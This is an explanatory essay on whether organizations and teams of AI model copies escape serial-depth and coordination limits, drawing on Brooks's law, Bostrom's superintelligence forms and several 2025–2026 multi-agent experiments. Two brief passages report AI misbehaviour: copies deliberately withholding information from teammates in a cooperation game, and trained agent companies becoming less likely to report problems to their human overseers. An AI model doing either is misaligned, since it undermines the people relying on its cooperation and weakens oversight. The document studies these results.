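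Estimates of λ, the exponent relating the number of researchers to the speed of progress, come from comparing total research effort with total progress rather than from counting duplicated projects. The value of 3/4 that some economists use implies that doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by 68 percent. The shortfall from a full doubling could come from duplication, coordination, less able recruits or waiting for results. A shared list of who is trying what might recover much of the loss if researchers keep repeating each other's work, but it would recover almost none if they are all waiting for the same two-year trial.

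## Does this limit how intelligent an organization can be?

If people can't share out a chain of thought, a company of 10,000 may be no better at it than the best person it employs. Writers on AI risk have reached that conclusion when comparing corporations with superintelligence, which means an intellect far beyond any human's. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some tasks that matter have large serial depth.
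2. The members of an organization think at human speed.
3. A group does better than its members only on work that they can divide.
4. So on a deep task, an organization performs about as well as its best member.

The fourth line could mean that the organization takes about as long as its best member, or that its answer is about as good as that member's. The three premises are about speed and the division of work, not the quality of answers, so at most they support the claim about time.

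### Three forms of superintelligence

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished three forms of superintelligence, which the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 5* summarizes. A speed superintelligence does what a person can do, but faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller minds and is especially good at tasks that break into parts. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans can't do in practice.

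According to AISafety.info, a website that answers questions about AI risk, companies come closest to collective superintelligence, although Bostrom reserved the term for systems much more powerful than any present group. A company can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of people could write an operating system in one minute, because that would take greater speed. The site also suggests that ten thousand average physicists would probably have failed to invent general relativity because they lacked the quality of Einstein's thinking.

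Each form corresponds to a different limit that an organization might face.

| Possible limit | Example | Form that would overcome it |
|---|---|---|
| How much work gets done | Auditing every company in a country | Collective |
| How soon a deep task is finished | Writing an operating system in a minute | Speed |
| How difficult an idea anyone can have | General relativity, from average physicists | Quality |

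Brooks's law and Amdahl's law concern the second limit. Amdahl's law gives a group's speedup over one worker, so it assumes that one worker could eventually do the job. If no member could solve a problem in any amount of time, the speedup is undefined. Brooks's law is also about when a project finishes. Brooks came closer to the third limit when he argued that a design should come from one mind, but that argument is about keeping the design consistent and doesn't depend on steps having to follow one another.

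A firm with enough unrelated audits to do can keep hiring auditors without first being limited by serial depth, the number of steps that must be done in order. Coordination may still make each auditor less productive.

### Airliners and Go

In Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early researcher on AI risk, says that corporations have no basic speed advantage over the people in them because speed "does not parallelize". He thinks they are far better than any individual at tasks that divide well. For example, Boeing's best airliner is surely better than one a single Boeing engineer could design. But if a company the size of Microsoft had tried to play Go in 2010, it could have done little more than find its strongest player, and would have lost to the world champion. He also cites the game in which Garry Kasparov beat a team of chess players from around the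 world.

He thinks corporate strategy is more like Go than like aircraft design, and that companies are usually worse strategists than their smartest employee. His evidence is informal. For example, he points out that a company's share price often falls after it does something stupid, so outsiders could see the mistake. He also points out that very few companies run internal prediction markets to pool what their employees know.

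A larger crowd has since done better than Kasparov's opponents. In April 2025 Magnus Carlsen, the world's top-ranked player, began a game against anyone on Chess.com who wanted to join. The crowd had five coaches, chose its moves by vote and forced a draw after 32 moves, according to TarjeiJS's *Magnus Carlsen Held To Draw By 143,000 Players In Largest-Ever Online Chess Game*. On the fifth move, 35 percent voted for a blunder that would have lost a piece, and it came within 700 votes of being played. One coach said that the players later became more organized and started looking for moves that might lose the game. The year before, Viswanathan Anand, a former world champion, had beaten about 70,000 players, according to Paul's *143,000 people teamed up to tie the world's top chess player*.

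One draw is weak evidence that a crowd can match a champion, and it's hard to be sure that none of the 143,000 players consulted a chess program. But these games hardly test speed. Carlsen's game lasted six and a half weeks (Michigan Public, 2025), which gave everyone over a day per move. If a crowd with that much time still loses to a champion, the champion plays better chess for some reason other than serial depth.

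### Groups on sequential tasks

The third premise, that groups gain only on work they can divide, is too strong. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* lists other ways groups can beat individuals, including catching each other's mistakes and averaging their estimates. It also briefly describes several experiments.

Some of the tasks in those experiments were sequential. In 1952 Taylor and Faust tested people on problems like the game of twenty questions, where a sensible player uses each answer to choose the next question. Pairs and groups of four both did better than individuals, but groups of four did no better than pairs. In 1936 Gurnee found that groups got through mazes faster than individuals, with fewer wrong moves. Groups may do better because their members catch each other's mistakes. In Shaw's 1932 study of reasoning problems, most of the suggestions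 that groups rejected on the problems that nobody solved were wrong, and usually someone other than the proposer rejected them.

Checking can save time even when each step must wait for the one before it. Someone who gets each of 100 steps right 99 percent of the time, and can't detect a mistake until the end, needs 2.7 attempts on average. If three people do every step independently and use the majority answer each time, they succeed about 97 percent of the time. Ignoring the time they spend comparing answers, they reach a correct result in well under half the time one person would need. Adding a thousand more people would save almost no further time, since three hardly ever fail and each attempt still takes 100 steps.

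The experiments are weaker evidence against the conclusion that an organization is only about as intelligent as its best member, because they mostly compared small groups with typical individuals. If each person has a 20 percent chance of solving a puzzle, and a group always recognizes a correct solution, a group of four will succeed 59 percent of the time. The group beats the average individual only because at least one member solved the puzzle. A 2010 study by Woolley and colleagues is harder to explain this way. It found that a group's performance across varied tasks depended more on its members' ability to coordinate than on their average or highest intelligence.

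### People and their computers

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, distinguishes two kinds of speed. Throughput is how much a system gets done in a given time, and latency is how long one item takes to pass through it. Mailing a hard drive has high throughput but very poor latency. Miles thinks companies are similar, because they can do an enormous amount of thinking in a year but can't react faster than the people a decision has to pass through.

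Organizations can prepare, though. *Superintelligence 5* uses the example of someone stealing chewing gum from Target, an American store chain. An employee can respond as quickly as anyone could because the company did its part of the thinking months or years earlier, when it worked out procedures and arranged for someone to be there. Similarly, the columns in a fast adding circuit compute results for both possible carries before the actual carry arrives. Preparing in advance is practical for shoplifting, but much less so for events nobody has thought of.

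Sebastian Benthall, then at the University of California, Berkeley, objected that an organization includes its computers as well as its people, and argued that many organizations are already more intelligent than any human. Economists model organizations as having preferences, and organizations are very good at satisfying those preferences. Luke Muehlhauser, who was worried about superintelligent AI, had told him that organizations don't qualify because they aren't better than people at some things, such as composing music. Benthall replied that we should judge an organization only by the skills its goals require. Muehlhauser had also said that the brains in an organization have to fit inside skulls, while an AI could be the size of a warehouse. Benthall answered that many organizations have warehouses full of computers. They can also raise money to buy more and pay for AI research, so they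 are working to make themselves more intelligent.

Benthall gave the example of the drugstore chain CVS, which analyzes purchases made with its loyalty cards to decide what to stock and what to charge, a task no person could do alone. He also described software companies that improve their own issue trackers, the programs they use to organize all their other improvements. One critic replied that people remain the bottleneck, and estimated that speech and reading carry at most 60 bits a second, compared with ten million in the optic nerve.

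By Amdahl's law, if human decisions take up a fifth of the time in a chain of work, even instantaneous computers can make the whole chain at most five times as fast. Benthall is right that the second premise leaves out the machines, but it still holds for the thinking that people do in the organization.

Benthall later described a different constraint in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017), which uses a mathematical model of a reasoning agent to argue that there are important limits on how far the agent can improve its predictions by modifying only itself. The paper is about AI, but the same presumably applies to a company that reorganizes itself without learning anything new about its customers.

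### Making the chain shorter

Organizations also change the tasks they face. Once everyone agrees on the dimensions of a plug, the people who make sockets don't have to wait for the people who make lamps. *What Is Collective Intelligence?*, a chapter from an academic book, makes the related point that digital technology lets large groups solve problems together in completely different ways than they could offline. This observation is general and doesn't establish how much of the sequential work disappears.

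For example, suppose a new engine needs 50 successive rounds of design, each with two days of thinking and five days of testing, for a total of 350 days. A simulator that cuts each test to half a day would shorten this to 125 days. Writing the simulator would take one engineer 20 years, but 40 people who divide the work perfectly could finish it in six months. They would then complete the first engine about 308 days after starting on the simulator, and each later engine in 125 days.

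The company has used work that divides easily to shorten work that doesn't. Its best engineer could not have done this alone, so the argument fails if it depends on the task being fixed. But the 100 days of thinking remain unless somebody finds a method that needs fewer rounds or gives some of the thinking to a machine.

This makes the first premise harder to apply. Some important tasks do have long chains, but the length of a chain depends partly on what earlier organizations have built. Part of a chain may also be waiting rather than thinking, as in a two-year medical trial.

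### Longer than a lifetime

Scientists have together completed chains of reasoning that no individual could live long enough to finish. In the discussion below *Superintelligence 5*, a researcher who worked on graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick, describes a short part of one such chain. For their first paper, the discoverers made some graphene, attached a few wires and took measurements at low temperature. Within several years, a publishable experiment might require placing a layer of boron nitride between two sheets, positioning wires exactly, and removing the material that everything had been resting on. Each experiment relied on what the field had learned from earlier ones.

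An organization can do far better on a chain like this than its best member, who would die before finishing it. But it can't finish any sooner than that member could with a long enough life. Suppose a discovery needs 200 years of thinking in sequence, and each researcher spends the first ten years of a 40-year career learning what is already known. If newcomers learn while their predecessors are still working, the chain takes 200 years. If learning took all 40 years, nobody would have time to add anything, and the chain would never be finished. The programmers in Ought's relay ran out of time in this way when they spent a whole ten-minute turn reading. Scientists mostly avoid this problem because a textbook can leave out the failures and detours, so a student can learn in a few months what took decades to discover.

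Another participant in that discussion was much gloomier about science, calculating from four lists of significant advances that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The participant guessed that the number of scientists grew by about as much. If so, adding scientists achieved almost nothing. But people who compile such lists may choose a similar number of advances from every period, however many there were. The remaining problems may also have become harder, as the graphene researcher argued.

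### Ideas that no member could have

The claim that an organization can't have better ideas than its members depends on a premise about the quality of thought. Miles provides one when he discusses ways to combine people. Specialists who work together have a wider range of skills than any individual, but each part of the work is only as good as a specialist can make it. A group can also ask everyone for an idea and choose the best. Miles modeled the quality of one person's idea as a bell curve with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 20. If the ideas are independent and the group always recognizes the best one, the expected results are as follows.

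| People | Expected quality of the best idea |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 10 | 131 |
| 100 | 150 |
| 1,000 | 165 |
| 8 billion | about 228 |

Miles reported smaller gains in his own simulation, with about 135 for a thousand people, but they leveled off in the same way. Nobody in this model waits for anybody else, so serial depth doesn't cause the leveling off. One person who had a thousand independent ideas over a lifetime would do as well as a thousand people in an afternoon.

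Miles argued that real groups do worse than the model because people tend to have similar ideas and don't always recognize a good one. His example was move 37, played by DeepMind's program AlphaGo in its 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol. The move looked like a mistake to an expert but helped AlphaGo win the game. Miles thought a company of human Go players would have rejected it even if someone had suggested it.

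However, DeepMind is also a company, and its people played move 37 by building a program that found it. They didn't need to understand the move because they could judge the program by how often it won. Miles had deliberately excluded organizations that use AI, while Benthall counted an organization's computers as part of it, so they partly disagree about what an organization includes. Bostrom allowed for organizations achieving things through AI they build, since he thought each form of superintelligence could eventually produce the others. In his view, all of them could eventually achieve the same things, even though they differ in what they can do directly.

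Bostrom suggested that a loosely organized group can't solve problems with "multiple complex interdependencies that do not permit of independently verifiable solution steps", in a passage Pollock quotes in his notes on *Superintelligence*. Bostrom thought some art, strategy and scientific breakthroughs might be like this. Such problems need not be deep, in the sense of requiring many steps. Conversely, a time-lock puzzle is extremely deep, but anyone can check each squaring separately.

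The example of the ten thousand physicists combines the limits on time and on ideas. General relativity took Einstein about eight years. Average physicists might have failed to find it in that time because they needed longer, perhaps a century, or because they could never have had the idea. Slate Star Codex's *Where The Falling Einstein Meets The Rising Mouse* (2017) recounts Yudkowsky's argument that the gap between an ordinary person and Einstein is trivial compared with the gap between a mouse and a chimpanzee. A small difference between brains might still determine who can have a certain idea, but the example assumes this without evidence.

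One reader of the AISafety.info article went further, suggesting that enough people, cleverly organized, could emulate a greater mind. In principle, they could do this by carrying out a computer's arithmetic by hand. A language model with 100 billion parameters needs roughly 200 billion operations to produce one token. A million clerks who each did one operation every ten seconds, and lost no time coordinating, would need 23 days per token and more than 60 years for a page or two of text. None of them would have to understand what they were writing. They would be limited by time rather than ideas, although somebody would still have to give them the program.

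### The version that survives

Serial depth limits only how soon an organization can finish a task. If even the best available method requires a long chain of human thinking, an organization can't finish much sooner than a capable member working alone with the same tools and knowledge, apart from the time it saves by catching mistakes. Yudkowsky's remark about speed and Bostrom's observation that organizations run by people work "on human timescales" support this narrower claim.

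The claim that an organization can't have better ideas than its best member has much weaker support, mainly a few crowd chess games and some thought experiments. It seems most plausible for decisions a company makes only once and can't test beforehand, such as whether to merge with a rival. DeepMind could let AlphaGo play thousands of games before trusting it, but a board of directors has to recognize the right answer before seeing how it turns out.

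## Do copies of one AI model pay the same coordination costs as people?

Brooks argued that adding people to a project means re-dividing the work, training the newcomers and communicating more. He was writing about workers who need weeks or months to learn a project. Copies of an AI model can read a project's documents in minutes, and they have no careers to protect. But they tend to have the same idea at the same time, which is less of a problem among people.

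### Ramp-up in minutes

A new copy has the same general skills as the existing copies. It still has to read the code, the plan and the decisions so far, but it can do this without interrupting anyone. A human newcomer can take months to make up for the time lost to training, while a copy may need only minutes. Adding a copy could therefore help a project due tonight, if there is separate work for it.

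Each new copy still has to read the project's code and notes. If these come to 200,000 tokens, 100 new copies must process 20 million tokens in total before starting useful work. An operator can also start a copy with the whole working memory of an agent already on the job, which no employer can do with a person. This preserves unwritten knowledge that human teams lose when a project changes hands, but the copy also inherits the original agent's misunderstandings.

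One experiment suggests how long an AI team takes to get going. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained a model to work as a small company. One copy acts as chief executive and hires up to eight others as specialists, each with different instructions. They share files and a message board. On a set of long tasks called EdgeBench, these companies started more slowly than a single agent because they were hiring and planning. Companies with two or four specialists overtook it after about 0.4 hours of estimated running time and stayed ahead for the rest of the 12-hour test.

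That ramp-up is short by human standards, but it comes from setting up a team at the start. Controlled experiments generally don't add copies to a project that is already late, so they test the coordination overhead behind Brooks's law rather than the law itself.

### Plenty of messages, little understanding

Copies can write to each other much faster than people can talk, but each can process only a limited amount of text at once. If a model's limit is 128,000 tokens, one copy can't process 3,000-token reports from 49 others at the same time.

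*SILO-BENCH* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) split the data for 30 computing tasks among 2 to 100 copies of a model. In the easiest tasks, such as finding the largest number, each copy only had to report one result from its share of the data. In the hardest, such as sorting the whole list, any part of the answer could depend on any copy's data. Every copy had to submit the complete answer. With GPT-OSS-120B, the success rates of teams of two were 15 to 49 percent lower than that of a single agent with all the data. For teams of fifty, they were 80 to 100 percent lower at the two harder of the three difficulty levels.

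The researchers concluded that the agents gathered the information but failed to combine it. On the easiest tasks, the best of their three models averaged 88 percent on a score that gives credit for nearly correct answers, but only 62 percent on exact success. This gap is weaker evidence for their conclusion than it looks, because an agent that never received a report from one of the others could also come close to the right answer.

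A large team can fail to share information even when each message is reliable. In *s³*, Jha, Faria and colleagues (2026) consider an agent that needs one piece of information from each of its N − 1 colleagues. If each transfer works with probability q, the agent gets everything with probability q^(N−1). When q is 95 percent, that probability is 95 percent for a team of two, 63 percent for ten and 8 percent for fifty. For a team of fifty to reach 90 percent, each transfer must work 99.8 percent of the time. The same arithmetic applies to people, and a hierarchy doesn't remove the problem if every piece must still arrive.

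SILO-BENCH is a severe test, since nobody would split up data that one agent could read alone. *CooperBench* (Khatua, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses more realistic work, with 652 programming tasks based on 12 open-source libraries. Each task involves adding two features that are compatible but usually affect the same code. Two agents build one feature each in separate workspaces. They can message each other but can't see each other's code. A program then merges their changes and tests both features.

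Pairs of agents running GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded on about 25 percent of the tasks, roughly half the rate of one agent that built both features. The pairs did worse even though each agent could take up to 100 actions, which gave a pair more capacity than a single agent. In a smaller trial with 46 tasks, success fell from 68.6 percent with two agents to 46.5 percent with three and 30.0 percent with four. More agents presumably meant more features that all had to work, so some decline was inevitable. If each agent had an independent 83 percent chance of doing its part, teams of two, three and four would succeed 69, 57 and 47 percent of the time. The actual decline was steeper, which suggests that the agents also interfered with each other's work.

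The agents spent up to a fifth of their steps on messages, which reduced conflicting edits but did not significantly raise the success rate. They were fairly good at agreeing who would edit which lines, but much worse at agreeing what the code should do. In one case, two agents divided the lines correctly but never discussed the values their code would use. Pairs that began with a plan had conflicting edits 29 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the others.

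Stanford HAI's *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) contrasts these agents with human programmers, who regularly divide responsibilities and check each other's work. But the researchers did not give the same tasks to pairs of people. Two engineers who couldn't see each other's code until the end might also do badly, which is one reason software teams merge small changes often.

### Dividing a fixed budget

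Researchers at Google and MIT ran the broadest comparison of ways to organize agents. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six kinds of task, for a total of 260 combinations of model, task and organization. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

- Independent: the agents work alone, and a final step joins their answers together without comparing them.
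- Centralized: an orchestrator assigns the work and checks the results.
- Decentralized: the agents discuss the problem with each other in rounds.
- Hybrid: an orchestrator is in charge, but the agents can also talk to each other.

The table shows how the teams' average success compared with a single agent's.

| Task | Success of one agent | Highest reported change with a team | Lowest reported change with a team |
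|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52.2% | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −39% | −70% |

The changes are relative, so a gain of 80.8 percent in financial analysis means success rose from 34.9 to 63.1 percent. The average change over all tasks and teams was −0.3 percent.

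Financial analysis is easy to divide among agents. One can read regulatory news while another reads company filings and a third looks at operations. The planning tasks involve making objects in the game *Minecraft*, where each step depends on the one before. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. A team split the recipe, inventory and crafting among three agents, although only the crafting needed its own agent. Kim and colleagues gave the two kinds of task almost the same complexity score, 0.41 and 0.42, so complexity alone can't explain why teams helped with financial analysis and hurt with planning.

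Kim and colleagues gave every team the same total computing budget as the single agent, so four agents had about a quarter of it each and used some of that on messages. This is a fair test for a customer who pays by the token. But Brooks's manager was willing to pay for more people in order to finish sooner. The 70 percent loss on planning doesn't show that adding three agents would hurt performance if the first one kept its full budget.

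Another often-quoted result of the study is that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times under an orchestrator. These numbers are estimates, from records of the agents' work, of how much extra computation coordination failures caused, not of how many more mistakes teams made. When Kim and colleagues compared the share of tasks that failed, the rate for teams was only about 1.1 to 1.3 times that of a single agent. Central checking seems to help, but much less than the larger figures suggest.

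Kim and colleagues also fitted a formula to predict success from the model's capability, the task and how the agents coordinated. On held-out data, it explained about 37 percent of the variation in success. A simpler formula, which used only the model's capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explained 36 percent, so the detailed coordination measurements added little. The full formula correctly predicted the best organization for a task 87 percent of the time, compared with 54 percent for a formula based on capability alone.

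*Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2026) reports as its most robust finding that teams help less when one agent already does well, and rarely help once it succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. The paper describes this as a practical rule, not a universal principle. The pattern is partly arithmetic, since an agent that succeeds 56 percent of the time can't improve by 80.8 percent without passing 100 percent. The single agent also had a much lower success rate in financial analysis than in planning, so some of the difference in how teams affected the two tasks may come from the room for improvement rather than from how well the tasks divide.

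### The best size for a team

Two studies tried to find the number of copies at which a team works best. *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of one to eight copies, which discussed exam questions for three rounds. The models were Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5, both from 2024. As the group grew, accuracy tended to rise and then fall with the larger versions of these models, while the small versions never benefited from being in a group. The pattern remained when the researchers added filler to the shorter discussions so that every group had the same amount of text to read.

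The samples are small, however. On abstract algebra, in the padded test, the larger Qwen model scored 61 percent with two agents, 73 percent with four and 65 percent with eight. Each subject had 17 questions, which the researchers ran three times, so these scores are 31, 37 and 33 correct answers out of 51. Chance could easily produce such differences. Because the agents also spoke one at a time, eight agents needed 24 turns in a row, and adding more could only make the group slower.

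In *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems*, Wu, Liang and Hu (2026) varied the number of agents building a web application from 1 to 32. In eight applications, tokens per agent fell until there were six to eight agents, then rose. The curve has the same shape as a team's finishing time plotted against its size when every pair of members has to talk.

Wu, Liang and Hu did not report finishing times or software quality in this test. If all the agents worked at once and shared the load equally, tokens per agent would be a rough measure of finishing time, and eight agents would be about the fastest team. But total tokens rose with every increase in team size, so one agent was the cheapest.

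In a separate test, agents worked as a version of Brooks's surgical team, with a coordinator and specialists who mostly communicated through it. On five applications, the team completed 84 percent of the required functions, compared with 51 percent for MetaGPT, an older system that gives agents the roles of a software company. But the team used four times as many tokens as MetaGPT and took almost six times as long. It completed slightly more than Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, 85.7 percent against 82.0 percent, with about the same number of tokens, though five applications are too few for that difference to mean much. The team took 214.5 seconds on average, compared with 159.7 for Claude Code, mostly because of one application that took twice as long.

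### Copies that don't share

Brooks's three costs would exist even if everyone on a team wanted the same thing. Real employees also compete for promotion and credit, and may keep useful information to themselves as a result. Copies of one model don't have these incentives, but some withhold information anyway.

Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), in *More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, had ten copies of a model play a 20-round game. Each copy always had two tasks, and each task required four pieces of information, most of which other copies held. A public directory listed which copy held each piece. Asking and sharing carried no penalty, and the instructions told every copy to maximize the group's total revenue. A simple program that always asked, shared and submitted at the first opportunity completed 204 tasks. The table shows how many tasks some of the models completed, as a percentage of that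 number. For the last two columns, the researchers automated one side of the exchange.

| Model | Normal game | Requests automated | Sharing automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79% | 99% | 89% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65% | 91% | 80% |
| o3-mini | 50% | 17% | 92% |
| o3 | 17% | 15% | 95% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 6% | 30% | 14% |

OpenAI's o3 did almost perfectly when the system shared information on its behalf, so it understood the game, but it did badly when its copies had to decide whether to share. Yadav and colleagues read the reasoning that the models wrote before each move and found that the weaker performers often deliberately withheld information.

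The result for o3-mini is harder to interpret. In the normal game its copies answered 95 percent of requests, but when the system made the requests for them, their score fell from 50 to 17 percent. The many automatic requests may have changed how the copies behaved, so this condition may not measure only willingness to share.

The remedies were simple. A small bonus for sharing helped the models that withheld information, and explicit rules about when to ask, share and submit roughly doubled the output of models that had trouble carrying out the tasks. An operator can give every copy a new incentive by changing a sentence in its instructions, which is much easier than changing what employees want.

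### The same idea at the same time

People on a team have different educations and experience, so they are likely to start looking for an answer in different places. Copies with the same weights and instructions often start in the same place.

Jha and colleagues built a maze that shows the problem. Every junction has three doors leading further in, and the exit is one of 27 rooms at the far end. Three copies that each have time to check nine rooms could cover all 27 between them, but copies with similar habits explore the same passages because they all see the doors in the same order.

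| How the copies search | Different rooms checked | Chance of finding the exit |
|---|---|---|
| All in the same order | 9 | 33% |
| Each in its own random order | about 19 | 70% |
| Each in a different third of the maze | 27 | 100% |

If a thousand copies all search the maze in the same order, they do no better than one. Researchers who don't talk to each other also duplicate work, but they would rarely all choose the same nine rooms. An operator who knows how the maze divides into parts can send each copy to a different one. This is harder in research, where the parts may be unknown.

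Shared mistakes reduce the value of a second opinion in a similar way. Suppose that n copies each estimate a quantity, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging this many independent ones:

n / (1 + ρ(n − 1))

This is Amdahl's law with ρ in place of the serial fraction. If ρ is 0.1, any number of copies is worth at most ten independent estimates, and if ρ is 0.5, at most two. Human experts also share errors because they learn from the same textbooks, but copies share all of their training.

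There is less direct evidence about how alike copies are on real tasks. Kim and colleagues measured the similarity of agents' output within a team and got averages between 0.41 and 0.50, where 1 means identical output. They had no human teams for comparison. They also tried 13 teams that mixed models. Mixed teams with an orchestrator scored 12.6 percentage points lower on average than teams of only the stronger model, and mixed teams that discussed the problem scored 2 points higher, largely because of their stronger members. These results are discouraging for mixing models as a fix, but adding a weaker model to a team is not a good test of variety. Teams of equally strong models with different training might do better.

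In CooperBench, copies of the same model did not predict each other well. Khatua and colleagues examined 50 failures by hand and attributed 42 percent of them to an agent that had received its partner's plan but acted as if the partner's code would not exist. They suggest this happens because developers train models to doubt claims they can't verify, which is sensible with strangers but unhelpful with a partner whose work they can't see.

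### Stronger models or better training?

Most of these results come from models trained to work alone, so different training might improve the agents' poor teamwork. The Stanford researchers expect training to help more than better prompts.

Greater general ability does not seem to be enough to make models work well together. *The Collaboration Gap* (2025) reported that models that do well alone often get much worse when they have to collaborate. Yadav and colleagues found almost no correlation between a model's general ability and its performance in their game, though eight models are too few to rule one out. *Compositional RL* (2026) compared larger groups of models and found that, among the most capable general-purpose ones, scores on individual tests did not predict how well a model worked with others. In CooperBench, the gap between working alone and working in pairs was widest for the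 leading models, partly because the weakest ones rarely succeeded even alone. SILO-BENCH is a partial exception. Its strongest model succeeded more than four times as often as its weakest, but still failed nearly two-thirds of the time.

Nearly all of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. They may also work together better, but the experiments give little reason to expect this unless their developers trained them to.

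The Chinese company Moonshot AI trained its model Kimi K2.5 to act as an orchestrator that divides a task among parallel sub-agents. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026), the reward had three parts: one for the final result, one for finishing sooner than a single agent would, and one for ensuring that every sub-agent completed its work. The developers gradually removed the last two during training so that the orchestrator couldn't earn rewards by starting unnecessary sub-agents. They trained only the orchestrator, not the sub-agents, because it is hard to tell which agent deserves credit for a result.

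Other researchers have succeeded with simpler rewards. Jha and colleagues trained teams of four copies of very small models, with no leader or assigned roles, and rewarded every copy equally if the team succeeded. In the maze, the copies learned to tell each other where they had been. This cut repeated work by nearly half, and the teams found the exit up to 9.4 percentage points more often than the same number of copies searching alone, with equal budgets for training and searching. In another task, each copy held one number and the team had to list them all. With eight copies, the trained teams solved more than 25 times as many problems as the best alternative, which must therefore have solved fewer than 4 percent. When the researchers rewarded each copy only for its own success, cooperation got worse.

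*CoRe-Code* (2026) found something similar in programming. As researchers trained an agent that plans the work for other agents, the benefit of collaborating rose steadily in all three small models they tested.

The mazes and number lists are toy problems, so the small company in *Avalon-M1* is a more useful test. Zarov and colleagues trained a model by rewarding all its copies for the company's result. It did better as a company of up to nine agents than as a single agent on 12 of 16 benchmarks, by 3.6 percentage points on average. On a set of advanced proof problems, its score rose from 23.8 to 39.0 percent. Two models without this training, one of them from the same base model, each did worse in the same kind of company than alone on 12 of the 16 benchmarks. This is the best evidence so far that poor teamwork is largely a matter of training.

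The training also changed how the copies organized themselves. Early on, most companies split the work by component, as CooperBench did. Later, about half of them had some copies build while others tested and reviewed. Copies reviewed each other's work in 67 percent of runs, up from 40 percent, and on large programming projects more of the specialists became team leaders. In two of three safety tests, however, the copies became less likely to report problems to the humans overseeing them, although they still almost always refused to do anything harmful themselves.

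Most of the improvement in scores came from the extra thinking, not teamwork. When a single agent used as many tokens as the company, it achieved about four-fifths of the gain, and eight copies working separately did about as well as the company if a selector chose among their answers. But the company was faster, reaching similar scores in about a third of the single agent's estimated time and just over half that of the eight separate copies. If nine agents are three times as fast as one, the parallelization exponent λ is about 0.5. That is within the range that Gote and colleagues' open-source data imply for people, though it is based on one mid-sized model and estimated times.

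The gains were largest on office and research tasks that divide easily. On the programming benchmarks, the trained companies did no better than a single agent.

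## What happened when many AI agents worked on one project?

The companies in the Avalon-M1 experiment had at most nine agents. In 2026 Anthropic, Cursor and OpenAI each put a larger team on a single project, ranging from 16 agents to about 10,000. None of them repeated its project with fewer agents, so we can't calculate a speedup. But the people who ran these projects described how the agents divided the work, what made them wait for each other, and how to avoid some of the waiting.

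### A compiler that could build Linux

In February 2026 Nicholas Carlini, in *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, described how 16 copies of Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler, a program that translates code in the programming language C into instructions a computer can run. Over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, the copies produced about 100,000 lines of code at a cost of just under $20,000.

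No copy was in charge. In each session, a copy started with an empty working memory, read the project's notes, chose a task, did it and merged the result into the shared code. Then a new session began. To claim a task, a copy added a small text file to a shared folder. If two copies claimed the same task, Git, the program that stored the code, forced the second to pick another. The copies could communicate only through these claims and the notes. Their changes often conflicted during merging, but they could usually resolve the conflicts.

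The claims mattered because each copy usually chose the problem that seemed most obvious, and without them, 16 identical copies would probably have chosen the same one.

Every session required a short ramp-up, with an agent starting with no knowledge of the project. Sessions lasted about 2.7 hours on average if all 16 copies ran day and night. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, found that the agents spent significant time getting oriented, so he told them to keep detailed progress files for their successors. He also gave them a quick version of the tests, which ran a random 1 or 10 percent of the full set. Each copy always ran the same sample, so it could detect whether it had broken something, and the samples differed between copies so that together they covered the full set.

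For most of the project, the work was easy to divide because there were hundreds of independent tests, and each agent took a different failing one. Once 99 percent of the tests passed, each agent tried to compile a different small open-source program instead.

Then the agents reached the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. A kernel that doesn't start presents the same failure to every agent. All 16 hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote each other's fixes, so 15 of them were adding nothing. Brooks had classed debugging as an indivisible task largely for this reason.

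Carlini got around this with GCC, an established compiler that already builds Linux correctly. His new test used GCC to compile most of the kernel's files, chosen at random, and the new compiler to compile the rest. If the kernel worked, the new compiler had handled its files properly. If it failed, the fault was in those files, and the test could compile some of them with GCC instead to narrow it down.

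For example, suppose the kernel has 1,000 files and the new compiler gets five of them wrong. If it compiles all 1,000, every copy gets the same broken kernel. If it compiles only a random 100, the sample contains none of the five bad files about 59 percent of the time and exactly one about 33 percent of the time. About four in five of the broken kernels therefore have a single bad file, and copies with different samples will usually be looking for different ones. By halving the list of possible files with each build, a copy can narrow 100 files to one in about seven more builds. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, and finding those took a further search.

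People often split up sequential work by guessing the intermediate results. The copies didn't need to guess, because GCC supplied a correct version of every file except the ones under test. GCC could do this because people had spent decades writing it. A team building the first compiler for a new language would have no such reference to check against. The test itself also came from Carlini, not the copies. He says most of his effort went into tests and the rest of the copies' working environment, and the count of 16 agents doesn't include that effort.

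The finished compiler can build a working Linux for three families of processor, as well as large programs such as the database PostgreSQL. It still had serious faults:

- The code it generates runs less efficiently than GCC's, even with GCC's optimizations switched off.
- It can't build every project, and its own versions of two companion tools, the assembler and the linker, were still buggy.
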